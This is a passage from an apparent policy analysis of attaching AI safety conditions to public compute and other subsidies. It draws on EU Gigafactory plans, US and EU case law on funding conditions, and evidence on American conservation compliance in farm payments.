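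The AI Now Institute studies the social effects of AI and is critical of large technology companies. Its *Redirecting Europe's AI Industrial Policy* (2024) calls for public-interest conditions on European funding, because the money could otherwise strengthen the companies that already dominate the market. The institute also opposes government tax breaks and other subsidies for data centres. On this view, a safety condition could make things worse by making a bad subsidy look respectable. That concern is reasonable for large grants to rich companies, but it applies much less to free machine time for a university.

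Others would supply advanced chips only to developers who accept oversight. This would reach even companies that don't want public money, since nobody can train a frontier model without chips. The requirement would be much closer to a licence than to an ordinary subsidy condition, because companies would need permission to buy chips. It would work only if the government controlled the chip supply, and very few governments do.

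### The case against conditions

Opponents argue that conditions slow down domestic developers while foreign rivals face none. They also worry that individually reasonable conditions will pile up. Ezra Klein made this complaint in *The Problem With Everything-Bagel Liberalism* (2023), a New York Times column about the CHIPS Act, the American subsidy programme for chip factories. Companies that wanted more than $150 million had to plan for their workers' childcare, among many other things. Biden's order on AI data centres also combined security rules with rules on clean power and labour.

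The CHIPS Act still attracted many applicants. The Commerce Department received more than 600 statements of interest, and companies asked for over $70 billion for the most advanced factories, on which it planned to spend about $28 billion. Recipients also agreed not to expand advanced chip production in China for ten years, a restriction that applied far beyond the factories the government was paying for. Companies will accept quite intrusive terms for several billion dollars, but compute programmes seldom offer nearly that much.

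The objection is much stronger for small applicants. An allocation of 50,000 GPU hours is worth €100,000 at €2 an hour, so an applicant who had to pay €150,000 for an outside evaluation would be better off declining it. The same evaluation would add 7.5 per cent to the cost of a €2 million allocation. The participation constraint is therefore easier to meet if conditions grow with the size of the grant, or if funders pay for the evaluation.

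European officials seem worried about deterring bidders. KI Bundesverband (2026), Germany's AI industry association, asked them to exclude any consortium in which a non-European hyperscaler had a dominant or controlling position. EuroHPC JU required an EU-controlled company as leader, but it let companies from many other countries take part because the EU market might not provide everything a site needs. It also allowed hyperscalers to be large customers because they could help a new site cover its costs. The Commission also signed letters of intent with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm (Avcioglu, 2026, *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories*). If the EU has to soften its position on sovereignty, which it cares about a great deal, a demanding safety condition would probably face at least as much resistance.

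Hardly anyone has had to meet a safety condition, so none of this is evidence that such conditions have slowed anyone down. Security standards for a new building are cheapest to meet during construction, and incident reporting takes little work unless there are many incidents. The concern about speed is strongest for conditions that make a developer wait for someone else's approval.

### Public and private compute compared

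JUPITER, in Germany, is the most powerful machine in the AI Factories network, with about 24,000 H100-equivalents by EuroHPC JU's estimate. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) places it among the ten most powerful systems in the TOP500. That ranking is weak evidence of how public computing compares with private, because owners enter voluntarily and many AI companies don't. JUPITER would need about five months to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, with no other users on the machine. Britain's Isambard-AI has about 5,400 chips, close to NAIRR in size.

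The Gigafactories would eventually provide much more compute. Officials usually give 75,000 H100-equivalents as the minimum, but that figure applies to a medium-sized site after its second phase. Such a site can open with 25,000, barely more than JUPITER has. If all seven sites met only their minimum requirements, they would have a total of 220,000 H100-equivalents in the first phase and 600,000 in the second.

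The Gigafactories' minimum power requirements give a better comparison with private clusters. In the second phase, four medium sites at 120 megawatts and three large ones at 150 come to 930 megawatts. The research group Epoch AI put the capacity of xAI's Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. One American company therefore already has, at a single site, roughly the power capacity that the EU hopes to spread across seven sites several years from now. The comparison is inexact because the Gigafactories' chips will be newer and should do more work per watt, and operators may build more than the minimum.

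The difference in spending is even wider. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*), or about $2 billion a day. At that rate, they would spend the public money set aside for the first phase of the Gigafactories (at least €2 billion) in a little over a day, and all the planned public support (€10 billion) in about six days. Some of their spending isn't for AI, but the conclusion would hold if only half of it were.

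Public money is also slow to arrive. EuroHPC JU extended the deadline for the medium-sized sites because some member states needed more time to complete their budget procedures.

### Who depends on public compute

Konstantin Pilz and colleagues collected data on more than 500 AI supercomputers worldwide for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), and found that the private sector's share of total performance had grown from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. The leading American developers use their own machines or rent from cloud companies, so none of them needs an allocation on a public supercomputer.

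Academic groups, public-interest projects and young companies need public compute much more. BLOOM, an open language model that an international group of researchers released in 2022, used more than a million GPU hours on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. Swiss universities trained Apertus, another open model, on the public Alps system. Without public machines, projects like these would have needed a wealthy sponsor or would not have happened. Such recipients would probably accept most of a funder's conditions, even demanding ones.

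Some start-ups need public compute at close to frontier scale. The Indian government chose Sarvam AI to build a national language model and supported it with 4,096 H100s for six months. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, dozens of times the compute used to train GPT-3. This grant is probably the best opportunity in any current programme to attach a safety condition, because it is large and the company could hardly replace it.

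A funder's influence over a recipient may not last. Mistral, the French AI company, thanked the operators of Leonardo, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Italy, when it released its first model in 2023. It has since raised billions of euros and made plans for its own data centres. A condition that ended with the first allocation would not have applied to Mistral's later, much more capable models. To keep its influence over such a company, a funder would need terms that last for some years, and would have to set them while the company was still small enough to agree.

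Safety conditions can also conflict with the publication and open-licence terms that funders already set. Models trained on public machines are often released with downloadable weights, and it makes no sense to require developers to guard weights against theft if they intend to give them away. For open models, safety conditions should apply before release, when the developer can still keep the weights private if the tests go badly. A funder that wants both openness and safety should say in advance which one prevails if a test finds something dangerous.

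### Land, power and tax relief

A government has more to offer rich developers when it controls something they can't easily buy. Sites with enough electricity are scarce, and a new grid connection can take years. In the invented example from the economic models, a frontier developer turned down $50 million of compute because the condition would have cost it $160 million. A month's delay cost the same developer $300 million. If a faster permit let it open a data centre three months earlier, and each month gained was worth as much as a month lost, the offer would be worth $900 million and the developer would accept.

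Tax relief can be just as valuable. Virginia, which has the largest concentration of data centres in the world, exempts qualifying ones from sales tax on their equipment. The exemption saved companies $928 million in the 2023 financial year, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state legislature's auditors, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC). To qualify, a company generally has to invest at least $150 million and create 50 well-paid jobs. These conditions cover only jobs and investment, but large companies sign agreements to meet them, so they don't object to conditions in principle.

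A state that also required safety measures would risk losing the data centre to a neighbour. JLARC estimated in 2019 that 90 per cent of the investment by companies with the tax exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. If that is roughly right, companies consider tax when choosing where to build. Many other states offer similar exemptions. A national government is better placed to set safety conditions than a single state, because moving abroad is harder and may bring export controls or security problems.

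Tax relief on equipment can reach AI developers more directly than land or permits, because it goes to the company that buys the chips, and some developers buy their own. These forms of support also give a government influence at different times. A permit is hard to take back once the building is finished. A lease gives the government influence for as long as it runs, at least if the government can end it when the tenant breaks the terms. A sales-tax exemption becomes valuable again each time the owner replaces its chips, every few years, so a government could add a safety condition for the next purchase without changing the tax relief on the previous one.

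## What the law lets a funder demand

The law limits the conditions a government can attach to public support, even if a developer would accept almost any terms. In the United States, the main limits come from constitutional rights and from Congress's control over spending. EU rules on procurement, subsidies and fair treatment sometimes impose similar limits. No court appears to have ruled on a safety condition for AI compute, so the best guides are cases about clinics, charities and farms.

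### Conditions inside and outside a programme

The American doctrine of unconstitutional conditions prevents the government from denying people a benefit because they exercise a constitutional right, even if it had no duty to offer the benefit. Otherwise it could use funding to impose restrictions it may not impose directly, for instance by giving grants only to people who agree not to criticise it. But every grant restricts its recipient somehow, so courts need a way to tell ordinary terms from those that infringe a constitutional right.

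In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), clinics challenged a rule that stopped them from counselling patients about abortion in federally funded family-planning projects, arguing that it violated their First Amendment right to free speech. The Supreme Court upheld the rule because it restricted only the funded projects. A clinic could still discuss abortion using other money if it kept those activities physically and financially separate, and it could avoid the rule altogether by declining the grant.

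In 1984, however, the Court had struck down a funding condition in *FCC v. League of Women Voters*. Congress had barred public broadcasters from airing editorials if they took federal grants. A station that got 1 per cent of its income from the government could not use the other 99 per cent to editorialise, so the ban restricted speech that the government wasn't paying for.

Chief Justice Roberts (2013), in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (AOSI), applied the same distinction to charities that fight HIV abroad. Congress had set two conditions on their funding. They could not spend the money on promoting prostitution, and they had to adopt a policy explicitly opposing it. Nobody challenged the first condition, which a charity could meet by controlling how it spent federal money. The Court struck down the second by six votes to two. A charity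 can't oppose prostitution only when it is spending federal money, so the condition would have controlled its speech in all its work, including work that private donors paid for. Roberts admitted that the line is "hardly clear", since a government can always describe its programme more broadly.

The government also argued that its grants might free up a charity's own money for purposes the government opposed. Roberts wanted evidence that this was happening, while Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought it was obvious: "Money is fungible." Compute earmarked for safety raises the same problem, since it could free up an AI company's own compute for other work. A funder that used this argument to defend restrictions on the company's other speech would need figures on how the company had shifted its own compute, and those are hard to get.

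### Grants to states

The best-known American case on funding conditions, *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), involved a state. In 1984 Congress had decided to withhold 5 per cent of certain highway funds from states where people under 21 could buy alcohol. The Supreme Court upheld the law and set out limits that courts still use. The spending must serve the general welfare. Conditions must be clear, relate to the purpose of the funding and not violate another part of the Constitution. The financial pressure must stop short of compulsion.

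The limit on compulsion protects states as governments. The Supreme Court enforced it in 2012, after Congress threatened to take away all existing Medicaid funding from any state that refused to expand the health programme. Lower courts have held that private recipients can't use this argument, because they aren't sovereign. An AI company therefore can't escape a condition by arguing that the offer was too valuable to refuse.

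The requirement that a condition relate to the funding's purpose applies more readily to AI compute. Justice O'Connor dissented in *Dole* because she thought the drinking age had too little to do with building roads. But she accepted that Congress is "entitled to insist that the highway be a safe one" (reprinted in the National Constitution Center's *South Dakota v. Dole*). On that reasoning, even a sceptical judge should let a government that pays for a model's training insist that the model be safe. A condition about the company's childcare or its other products would be harder to defend.

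### The Iowa wetland case

Conservation compliance is a closer match for an AI safety condition than highway funding, because the recipient is private and the condition governs what the recipient does. Farmers who turn wetlands into cropland lose federal farm benefits. A farm company challenged this rule in *CTM Holdings, LLC v. United States Department of Agriculture* (N.D. Iowa 2025).

CTM Holdings, which leases its land to a tenant, bought about 72 acres in Iowa in 2022. The Department of Agriculture had classified nine forested acres of that land as wetland in 2010. James Conlan, the company's main owner, wanted to clear trees to plant crops. Under the department's rules he could cut down the trees on the nine acres, but digging out the stumps would generally count as converting the wetland. A department employee warned him that a violation would endanger all the farm's benefits, including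 those of any tenant, and CTM's tenant farmed more than 2,000 acres elsewhere.

The company sued in April 2024 and made five claims:

- Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce doesn't extend to wetlands like these.
- The condition makes farmers give up their freedom from such regulation in return for benefits.
- It also makes them give up their right to compensation when the government takes their property.
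- The department's definition of a converted wetland is broader than the statute allows.
- The department unlawfully restricts owners' right to a review of an old classification.

The third claim relied on a comparison with an easement, a legal right over someone else's land. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment and Request for Oral Arguments* (2025), filed for the company, called the condition a demand for a "perpetual conservation easement".

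Chief Judge C.J. Williams rejected the whole case in May 2025. He found first that the company had no right to sue. It had never asked the department to review the 2010 classification, so the court had no recent decision to examine, and the company's loss was speculative. If the land was as dry as the company said, a review should have solved the problem. Even if the land was wetland, the company might have kept its benefits by showing that the damage was minimal or by making up for it.

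Williams also explained why most of the claims would have failed anyway. Congress had used its spending power, so the limits on its commerce power didn't matter. The company had accepted the benefits voluntarily and could still use its land however it liked, though it risked losing some of those benefits. It couldn't demand compensation for a taking because the benefits already compensated it for leaving the wetland alone. Its coercion claim failed because a company isn't a state. The company also hadn't shown how badly losing the benefits would hurt it, and the condition didn't require it to give up any constitutional right.

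The absence of a constitutional right matters most for AI, because the wetland condition reaches well beyond a single piece of land. *The Constitutionality of the Swampbuster* (Hartman, 2025) gives the example of a farmer with three parcels who converts a wetland on one and loses benefits on all of them. A condition that broad would probably be unconstitutional if it restricted speech. It survives because nobody has a constitutional right to drain a wetland and keep collecting farm payments.

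The Liberty Justice Center, which also represented the company, said it would appeal (DTN, *Court Rules in Favor of Swampbuster*, 2025). The company then let the deadline of 28 July 2025 pass, according to *Clean Water, Sustainable Agriculture Groups Vow Continued Vigilance to Protect Wetlands* (2025) by the Iowa Environmental Council, which had joined the case to defend the condition. The ruling is final, but the same lawyers could bring a new case, perhaps for a farmer who has actually lost benefits. In *What Are You Doing in My Swamp?*, Spindler-Krage (2026) considers judges' growing hostility to land-use regulation a threat to the condition.

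The ruling has modest authority as a precedent. Other courts don't have to follow a district judge, and they can treat Williams's views on the Constitution as unnecessary to the decision, because he had already decided that the company couldn't sue. But the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the same condition in *Horn Farms v. Johanns* (2005). *Swampbuster Stands, Part 2* (Hockenberry, Coppess and Endres, 2025) connects these cases to a 1942 Supreme Court ruling on wheat quotas, in which the justices saw nothing unfair in the government regulating what it subsidises.

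### Three possible conditions for an AI developer

Suppose an American agency gives a company free compute to train one model, and the company trains its other models with its own money.

The agency could almost certainly require the company to secure the funded model's weights while they are on the public machines, because the requirement concerns conduct inside the programme. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, although courts haven't settled the question. Even if weights were speech, *Rust* would give the agency a lot of control over how the projects it funds handle them.

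A university would have a better chance than a company of successfully challenging a funding condition. The Court noted in *Rust* that universities are so important to free expression that vague or overly broad conditions on their funding can be unconstitutional. So a ban on releasing "dangerous" weights would be easier to attack than one that names the tests and the scores that count as dangerous.

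A duty to publish a safety report compels the company to speak, which brings it closer to the condition in AOSI. A report limited to the funded model's results on certain tests resembles the progress reports that many grants require. But the agency couldn't make the company declare that advanced AI threatens humanity, because that is a belief. Some reports would be harder to classify. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and policed categories such as hate speech and extremism. The court thought this forced them to reveal opinions on controversial subjects. A requirement that a developer report which of its model's political answers were harmful could meet the same objection. A duty to report on the company's unfunded models could also be challenged, because that speech would be outside the programme.

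Whether the agency can require a safety policy that also covers unfunded models depends on what the policy contains. The agency could not make the company endorse the government's view of AI risk, for the same reason the government could not make charities oppose prostitution. It would have a much stronger case for requiring the company to guard all its weights against theft and test every model before release. Williams's reasoning would support that, because a company has no obvious constitutional right to leave its weights unguarded. Requiring the company to stop publishing research it had paid for itself would look more like the ban on editorials.

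The agency could lower the legal risk by letting the company do its unfunded work through a separate affiliate. The Court said that an option like this would have made the ban on editorials constitutional. But it could defeat the purpose of safety conditions, since the company could train its most dangerous model in the affiliate. The agency would do better to require testing and security throughout the company and leave out restrictions on speech, which are the conditions that need an affiliate option.

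### Congress or an agency acting alone

These limits apply even to conditions that Congress writes. An agency must also show that it had the power to impose a condition. The Congressional Research Service's *Litigation Over the Trump Administration’s Grant Terminations* describes federal spending power as belonging to Congress alone, unless Congress has delegated it to the executive branch.

The Trump administration has tested this principle by adding conditions on immigration, diversity and other subjects to existing grant programmes. In September 2025 a federal court rejected immigration conditions on disaster funding, partly because they were too vague for states to know what they were accepting. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, lists similar rulings from April and June 2025. In August 2026 a federal appeals court kept an injunction against several such conditions on grants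 to local governments, but ordered the lower court to narrow the part about anti-discrimination terms. One judge would have allowed the other conditions.

Most of these cases involve states and cities, but private recipients have had some success too. Freedom Network USA, a coalition of groups that work against human trafficking, challenged grant conditions based partly on two executive orders. It argued that the conditions violated free speech and the separation of powers, among other things. Federal judge Kennelly granted the coalition a temporary restraining order the day after it asked for one (Kennelly, 2026, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*).

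The law on funding conditions is still developing. Huberfeld and Lawrence (2026) argue in *The Missing Constitutional Law of Executive Conditions* that courts in early rulings paid too little attention to whether a condition came from Congress or from the executive branch using its own powers. The Regulatory Review's *Federal Spending Will Be the Next Big Separation-of-Powers Fight* (2026) interprets three recent Supreme Court orders as signs that the justices will soon take up the question of who controls federal spending.

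The safest course is for Congress to write the safety condition and let an agency fill in the technical details. CTM's fourth claim concerned a statute that covers wetlands someone has drained, filled or "otherwise manipulated" to grow crops, and a department rule that adds the removal of woody vegetation. Since 2024, courts no longer have to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute, but Williams upheld the rule because the addition fitted the statute's wording and the department knows how farmers alter wetlands. If Congress told recipients of federal compute to protect model weights, an agency could probably specify the encryption and access controls. It would have more trouble turning a general instruction to support AI research into a duty to accept outside evaluations.

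President Biden set safety terms for data centres on federal land by executive order, so a company could have argued that the departments' leasing powers didn't cover such terms. The order was revoked before any court had to decide. Conditions on government purchases can be challenged on the same grounds. Several federal appeals courts blocked Biden's 2021 requirement that federal contractors' staff be vaccinated against COVID-19, because the procurement law he relied on didn't clearly give him that power.

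### Changing the terms during an award

A condition that would have been lawful at the start of an award may be unlawful if the funder adds it later. In *Bennett v. New Jersey* (1985), the federal government wanted the state to repay about $1 million of education money spent in ineligible schools in the early 1970s. Congress had relaxed the eligibility rules in 1978, and New Jersey argued that the new rules should apply. The Supreme Court disagreed, because a recipient's duties normally depend on the law in force when the government made the grant. The same principle protects recipients when later rules are stricter. The Court had said in *Pennhurst v. Halderman* (1981) that Congress can't surprise states with new conditions after they have accepted the money.

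Both cases involved states, but an award to a private laboratory also resembles a contract, and an agency normally can't change it alone. The agency can attach new terms to the next award or offer the recipient something extra for agreeing to a change. It can also update particular terms, such as a security standard, if the original award clearly reserves the right to do so.

If a termination clause lets an agency end an award whenever it likes, the agency can get round this by threatening to do so unless the recipient accepts a new condition. The government-wide grant rules let agencies end an award that no longer serves the programme's goals or the agency's priorities, as far as the law and the award's terms allow. Agencies cancelled thousands of grants in 2025, often for this reason. In one case before the Southern District of New York (2026), the plaintiffs said at least 1,400 recipients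 of humanities grants had received materially identical termination notices within three days.

Some judges have restricted agencies' power to end awards. *Court Limits Termination of Existing Grants*, a note by the law firm Dorsey, describes a ruling that agencies can't end an award because their priorities changed after they made it. The court reasoned that recipients can't knowingly accept a condition if the agency may later change the goals they have to meet. Agencies can still change their priorities for future awards and end an award if the recipient breaks its terms. On this reasoning, an agency could cancel a training project if the developer broke a safety condition in the original award, but not because the project didn't serve a safety priority the agency adopted later.

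Executive Order 14332, from August 2025, told the White House budget office to make all discretionary grants terminable "for convenience", meaning without any fault by the recipient. It also told agencies to add such clauses to existing awards where they could. *Court Ruling Limits Agencies’ Power To End Grants Based on Changing Priorities*, a note from the law firm Feldesman, warns that terminations for convenience leave recipients very uncertain. An agency that cared about safety could use such a clause to demand tests halfway through a project. But its next head could use the same clause to drop the project for any reason, so developers would value the support less and accept fewer conditions in return.

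Recipients who sued have had mixed results. The federal appeals court in Boston largely upheld a block on the Trump administration's funding freeze, Reuters reported (Raymond, 2026, *Trump administration cannot implement ‘sweeping’ funding freeze, US court rules*). But in January 2026 the Fourth Circuit, another appeals court, overturned a ruling that had protected the grants of six cities and 13 non-profit groups, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists (*Trump’s Grant Terminations Upheld by Fourth Circuit Court of Appeals*).

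The government argues that many of these disputes belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but usually can't order an agency to continue a grant. The Constitutional Accountability Center, an advocacy group, objects that this court has no power to hear the constitutional claims. Damages two years later would be a poor remedy for a laboratory that loses its chips halfway through pre-training.

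### European law

EU law has no separate doctrine of unconstitutional conditions. The Charter of Fundamental Rights protects free expression, scientific research and the freedom to run a business, but it allows proportionate restrictions that have a basis in law. A funder must show that a condition suits its purpose and burdens the recipient no more than necessary. Other limits depend on the form of support.

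When governments buy computing time, as they plan to do from the Gigafactories, procurement law applies. Under the main EU directive, from 2014, public buyers can set conditions on how a supplier performs the contract, if they announce the conditions in advance and link them to what they are buying. According to the preamble, the required link rules out conditions on a company's general corporate policy. A buyer could therefore require an operator to secure the machines it uses for the contract, but probably not to adopt a safety policy for its whole business. EU bodies such as EuroHPC JU buy under separate financial rules with similar principles.

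In *EVN and Wienstrom* (2003), the Court of Justice applied the same test to award criteria, which a buyer uses to choose the winning bid. An Austrian public buyer invited bids to supply electricity and gave 45 per cent of the marks for renewable energy. The Court accepted that weight, but ruled that the buyer could not award the marks for renewable electricity beyond what the contract needed, or for claims it had no way to check. A tender that rewarded bidders for the safety of models unconnected with the contract, or for safety promises that nobody could verify, would have the same faults.

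Procurement law also generally requires a new tender for a substantial change to a contract, unless the original documents contain a clear clause on how the terms may change. If the EU wants the option of adding safety conditions to the Gigafactories' second phase, it should put such a clause in the first contracts.

Grants leave a funder more room. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, already requires recipients to follow ethics and security rules, and the EU can reduce or end a grant if they don't. Under the programme's standard agreement, the two sides can amend the grant as long as the changes don't call the original award into question or treat other applicants unfairly. A funder and a developer could therefore agree on an extra security measure mid-project, but not on a change so large that other applicants might have won under the new terms.

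National subsidies also have to comply with state-aid law, which restricts public support that favours particular companies and distorts trade within the EU. Governments generally need the European Commission's approval before they pay, though small amounts and aid for some kinds of research are exempt. Machine time worth €100,000 could fit within the usual exemption for small aid, which covers up to €300,000 per company over three years. The rules don't apply to money that EU bodies manage directly. State-aid law doesn't stop a government from asking for more safety than the general law requires. But a safety condition doesn't make aid lawful if it needed approval and didn't get it, and the company would usually have to repay the aid with interest even if it had kept all its promises.

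Penalties must be proportionate too. In a 1985 case, the authorities had kept a British sugar trader's entire deposit of about £1.7 million because it applied for export licences a few hours late. The Court of Justice ruled that this was too harsh for a minor breach. A funder that took back a whole year's compute because a safety report arrived a day late would probably lose for the same reason. A funder could be much stricter with a developer that skipped the tests.

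Recipients who relied on a specific assurance can also claim a legitimate expectation. A Dutch farmer named Mulder had accepted European money to stop selling milk for five years. Before he could start again, the European Community introduced milk quotas based on recent production, so he received no quota. In 1988 the Court ruled in his favour, because the Community had paid him to stop selling milk and couldn't then penalise him for it.

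Investors can't rely on every rule staying the same, however. In a 2021 case brought in part by the Italian trade association Anie, the Court held that EU law did not in principle stop Italy from cutting solar subsidies it had promised in long-term agreements. The payments weren't yet due, and a careful investor could have seen that the scheme might change. A developer in the middle of a training run would have a much better claim if its award fixed the safety terms until the end of the run. A funder that wants the option to tighten safety terms should say in the call for applications which terms may change and when.

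## Farm payments tied to conservation

Since 1985, American farmers have had to protect their soil and wetlands to keep federal benefits. This requirement, known as conservation compliance, has a far longer record than any condition on AI funding. Congress introduced it in the Food Security Act, partly because its farm policies were working against each other. *Environmental Compliance in U.S. Agricultural Policy* (Claassen, Breneman and colleagues, 2004) describes evidence that crop subsidies in the 1970s and early 1980s encouraged planting on easily eroded land, while other programmes paid to limit the damage. A government that funds AI safety research but also provides compute without conditions could create a similar conflict.

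### The rules for wetlands and erodible soil

The wetland rule, which farmers call Swampbuster, denies benefits to anyone who drains, fills or dredges a wetland to grow crops on it. Under the original law, farmers lost benefits only in years when they planted an annual crop on the converted land. Hartman explains that they could therefore plant crops when prices were high and they didn't need federal help, then switch to hay when prices fell. Congress closed this loophole in 1990. Farmers who have drained a wetland for crops since 28 November of that year lose benefits even if they plant nothing, and get them back only after restoring the wetland.

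The soil rules apply to highly erodible land. Soil scientists estimate how much soil the land would lose each year if it were kept tilled and bare. The land is highly erodible if that loss is at least eight times T, the yearly loss it can tolerate without long-term damage to its productivity. A farmer needs an approved conservation plan for any field where such land makes up at least a third of the area or covers at least 50 acres. The Department of Agriculture has approved more than 1,600 combinations of practices, but about half of the plans rely only on rotating crops, tilling less and leaving stalks on the ground after harvest.

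Sodbuster, the stricter rule, applies to erodible land that farmers bring into crop production after 1985 and requires them to keep erosion down to T, whatever it costs. The department first wanted the same standard for land already in crops, but by 1987 it had concluded that reaching T, or even twice T, would make farming unprofitable on much of that land. It therefore accepted "alternative" plans that reduced erosion significantly at a reasonable cost. This made the condition easier to accept, but some of the plans left erosion at twice T or more.

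### What a farmer stands to lose

A farmer who breaks either rule can lose crop payments, disaster aid, conservation payments, subsidised loans and, since 2014, help with crop-insurance premiums. The loss applies to the whole farm. In 2021 the average commercial farm, with a gross cash income of at least $350,000, received $66,314 in government payments, according to Hartman, while the average small farm received $8,354.

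Direct payments tied to conservation conditions rose from $8.2 billion in fiscal year 1998 to $27.5 billion in 2000, then fell to $12.5 billion in 2002. Congress sets farm payments mostly to support incomes, so the pressure on farmers to conserve soil rises and falls for reasons unrelated to soil.

The Economic Research Service, the department's research arm, has compared the benefits with the cost of complying. Nobody has good data on that cost for individual farms, so Claassen, Bowman and colleagues (2017), in *Conservation Compliance*, used cropland rent as an upper limit, since a farmer who had to spend more than the land could earn would stop growing crops on it. At 2010 crop prices, about 25 million acres of cropland in highly erodible fields were on farms where the benefits exceeded this limit. Another 27 million acres were on farms where the benefits were less than 40 cents per dollar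 of rent, and 9 million were on farms that received no benefits.

The incentive is weakest on farms where most of the cropland is erodible, because the owner must protect much more land for the same kind of payments. Many of these farms are in the western Corn Belt, which has some of the highest rates of water erosion in the country. Compute funders have a similar problem with frontier developers.

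Actual costs were often well below the rent. In 2004 Claassen and colleagues looked at what farmers had accepted to adopt the same practices in a voluntary programme. Three years of payments for reduced tillage were worth an average of $20 an acre in total, and 95 per cent of participants accepted $33 or less. By comparison, farm payments of $15 an acre each year are worth about $79 over six years. Among farms in the payment programmes, those that received at least $15 per erodible acre had about two-thirds of the erodible cropland.

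### The effect on soil erosion

Erosion on American cropland fell by nearly 40 per cent between 1982 and 1997. Farmers were also adopting new methods for other reasons, and the government was paying them to retire land through the Conservation Reserve Program. Claassen and colleagues tried to isolate how much of the decline was due to the condition on farm payments by subtracting every reduction the condition couldn't have caused directly.

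| Cropland erosion, 1982 to 1997 | Million tons a year |
|---|---|
| Total reduction | 1,174 |
| Less: reduction on land that wasn't highly erodible | 442 |
| Less: reduction from erodible land going out of crops | 365 |
| Less: reduction below T, which the rules didn't require | 36 |
| Less: reduction on farms without payments | 36 |
| Remainder | 295 |

The second subtraction removes the effect of the Conservation Reserve Program and of farmers giving up erodible cropland for other reasons, such as low crop prices. This leaves 25 per cent of the total. Claassen and colleagues attribute all of this remaining reduction directly to the condition, although they accept that other factors, such as technical change, may have contributed.

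Their figures suggest that the condition caused much less than 25 per cent of the national reduction. On highly erodible cropland, excess water erosion, meaning erosion above T, fell by 47 per cent on farms with payments and by 41 per cent on farms without them. Excess wind erosion fell by 31 per cent and 14 per cent respectively. Both groups could sell their crops at market prices and buy the same new equipment. If the farms with payments would otherwise have improved at the same rate as the others, the condition explains only about 7 per cent of the national reduction. This comparison is crude because farms without payments raise livestock more often and are concentrated in different regions. Still, 25 per cent looks more like an upper limit on the direct effect than a best estimate.

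The 2017 study by Claassen and colleagues makes a better comparison. The department decides field by field which land needs a plan, so erodible soil needs one if it lies in a mostly erodible field, but not if it makes up a small corner of a flatter one. The study used a national survey that estimates erosion at the same points every five years. It compared erodible points in regulated fields with erodible points in unregulated ones, allowing for differences such as farm size and soil. All the points were on land eligible for crop payments, and all had been in crops throughout 1982 to 2012, which excludes land retirement. Changes in crop prices should have affected both groups similarly.

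Between 1982 and 1997, water erosion fell by 6.6 tons an acre in the regulated fields and by 3.9 tons in the unregulated ones. The difference of 2.7 tons is statistically significant and amounts to about 40 per cent of the reduction in the regulated fields. The study's percentages imply that both groups started at 16 or 17 tons an acre, so a much worse starting point doesn't explain the regulated fields' greater improvement. Wind erosion fell by 3.2 and 2.3 tons respectively, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance.

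This method may miss part of the effect. A farmer who bought equipment to comply on one field probably used it on others, which would have reduced erosion in the comparison group too. Farmers might also have adopted the same practices without the condition, only later.

The two studies' results also differ on which kind of erosion the condition reduced. Farms with and without payments differed most in wind erosion, while regulated and unregulated fields differed clearly only in water erosion. The later comparison is more convincing because the land it compares is more alike. It supports a real but moderate effect, though the national total is still uncertain.

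An article in Choices, an agricultural economics magazine, went further and claimed that the condition had reduced erosion more than any other current farm-bill environmental programme. The 2004 figures don't support this. Claassen and colleagues put the reduction at 400 million tons a year on land retired through the Conservation Reserve Program, compared with at most 295 million for the condition.

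### The effect on wetlands

The evidence on wetlands is weaker. Farmers converted an average of 593,000 acres of wetland to crops each year between 1954 and 1974, and 235,000 a year over the next decade. The average was 31,000 acres from 1982 to 1992 and 26,000 from 1992 to 1997. The numbers come from different surveys, but the decline clearly began long before 1985. Congress also ended tax breaks for converting land in 1986, and the Clean Water Act restricted some drainage. By then, farmers had probably already drained the wetlands that were easiest to convert.

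Researchers can't repeat the comparison between neighbouring fields, because Swampbuster applies to wetlands generally. Claassen and colleagues instead estimated in 2004 how much wetland would be worth draining if no policy prevented it. About 92 million acres were potentially subject to the rule, but only 12.9 million were next to existing cropland, and between 1.5 and 3.3 million were productive enough to be worth converting. The department had restored less than 3 million acres of wetland since 1990, so draining that much could have offset much of the restoration.

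The incentive to comply is strong in the five northern states where the 2017 study could measure it. About 75 per cent of the wetland that farmers might want to convert was on farms whose benefits exceeded the rental value of all their land subject to the conditions. Less than a tenth of the land on these farms was subject to either rule, so the owners could keep all their benefits by leaving a small area alone. Developers would likewise find a safety condition on compute easier to accept if it affected only a small part of their work.

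### Crop insurance, removed in 1996 and restored in 2014

Farmers who broke the conservation conditions could originally lose their crop-insurance premium subsidies along with other benefits, but Congress exempted the subsidies in 1996 because it wanted more farmers to buy insurance. The National Sustainable Agriculture Coalition, which supports the conditions, says that participation in crop insurance took off four years later. Insurance eventually covered at least 80 per cent of the four main crops, and the government paid about 60 per cent of the premiums. A growing share of farm support therefore came without conservation conditions, which weakened the incentive to comply, until Congress made the subsidies conditional again in 2014.

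If farmers had complied only because of the money at stake, erosion might have risen after 1996. Claassen and colleagues found no significant change on highly erodible cropland between 1997 and 2012, in regulated or unregulated fields. This is a weak test of whether the money mattered, because farmers could still lose their other payments. Many also had their own reasons to continue. About 90 per cent of farmers who adopted conservation tillage said they received no payment for it, and the practice can save fuel and labour. A condition can have a lasting effect if it gets people to adopt a practice they later find worth keeping.

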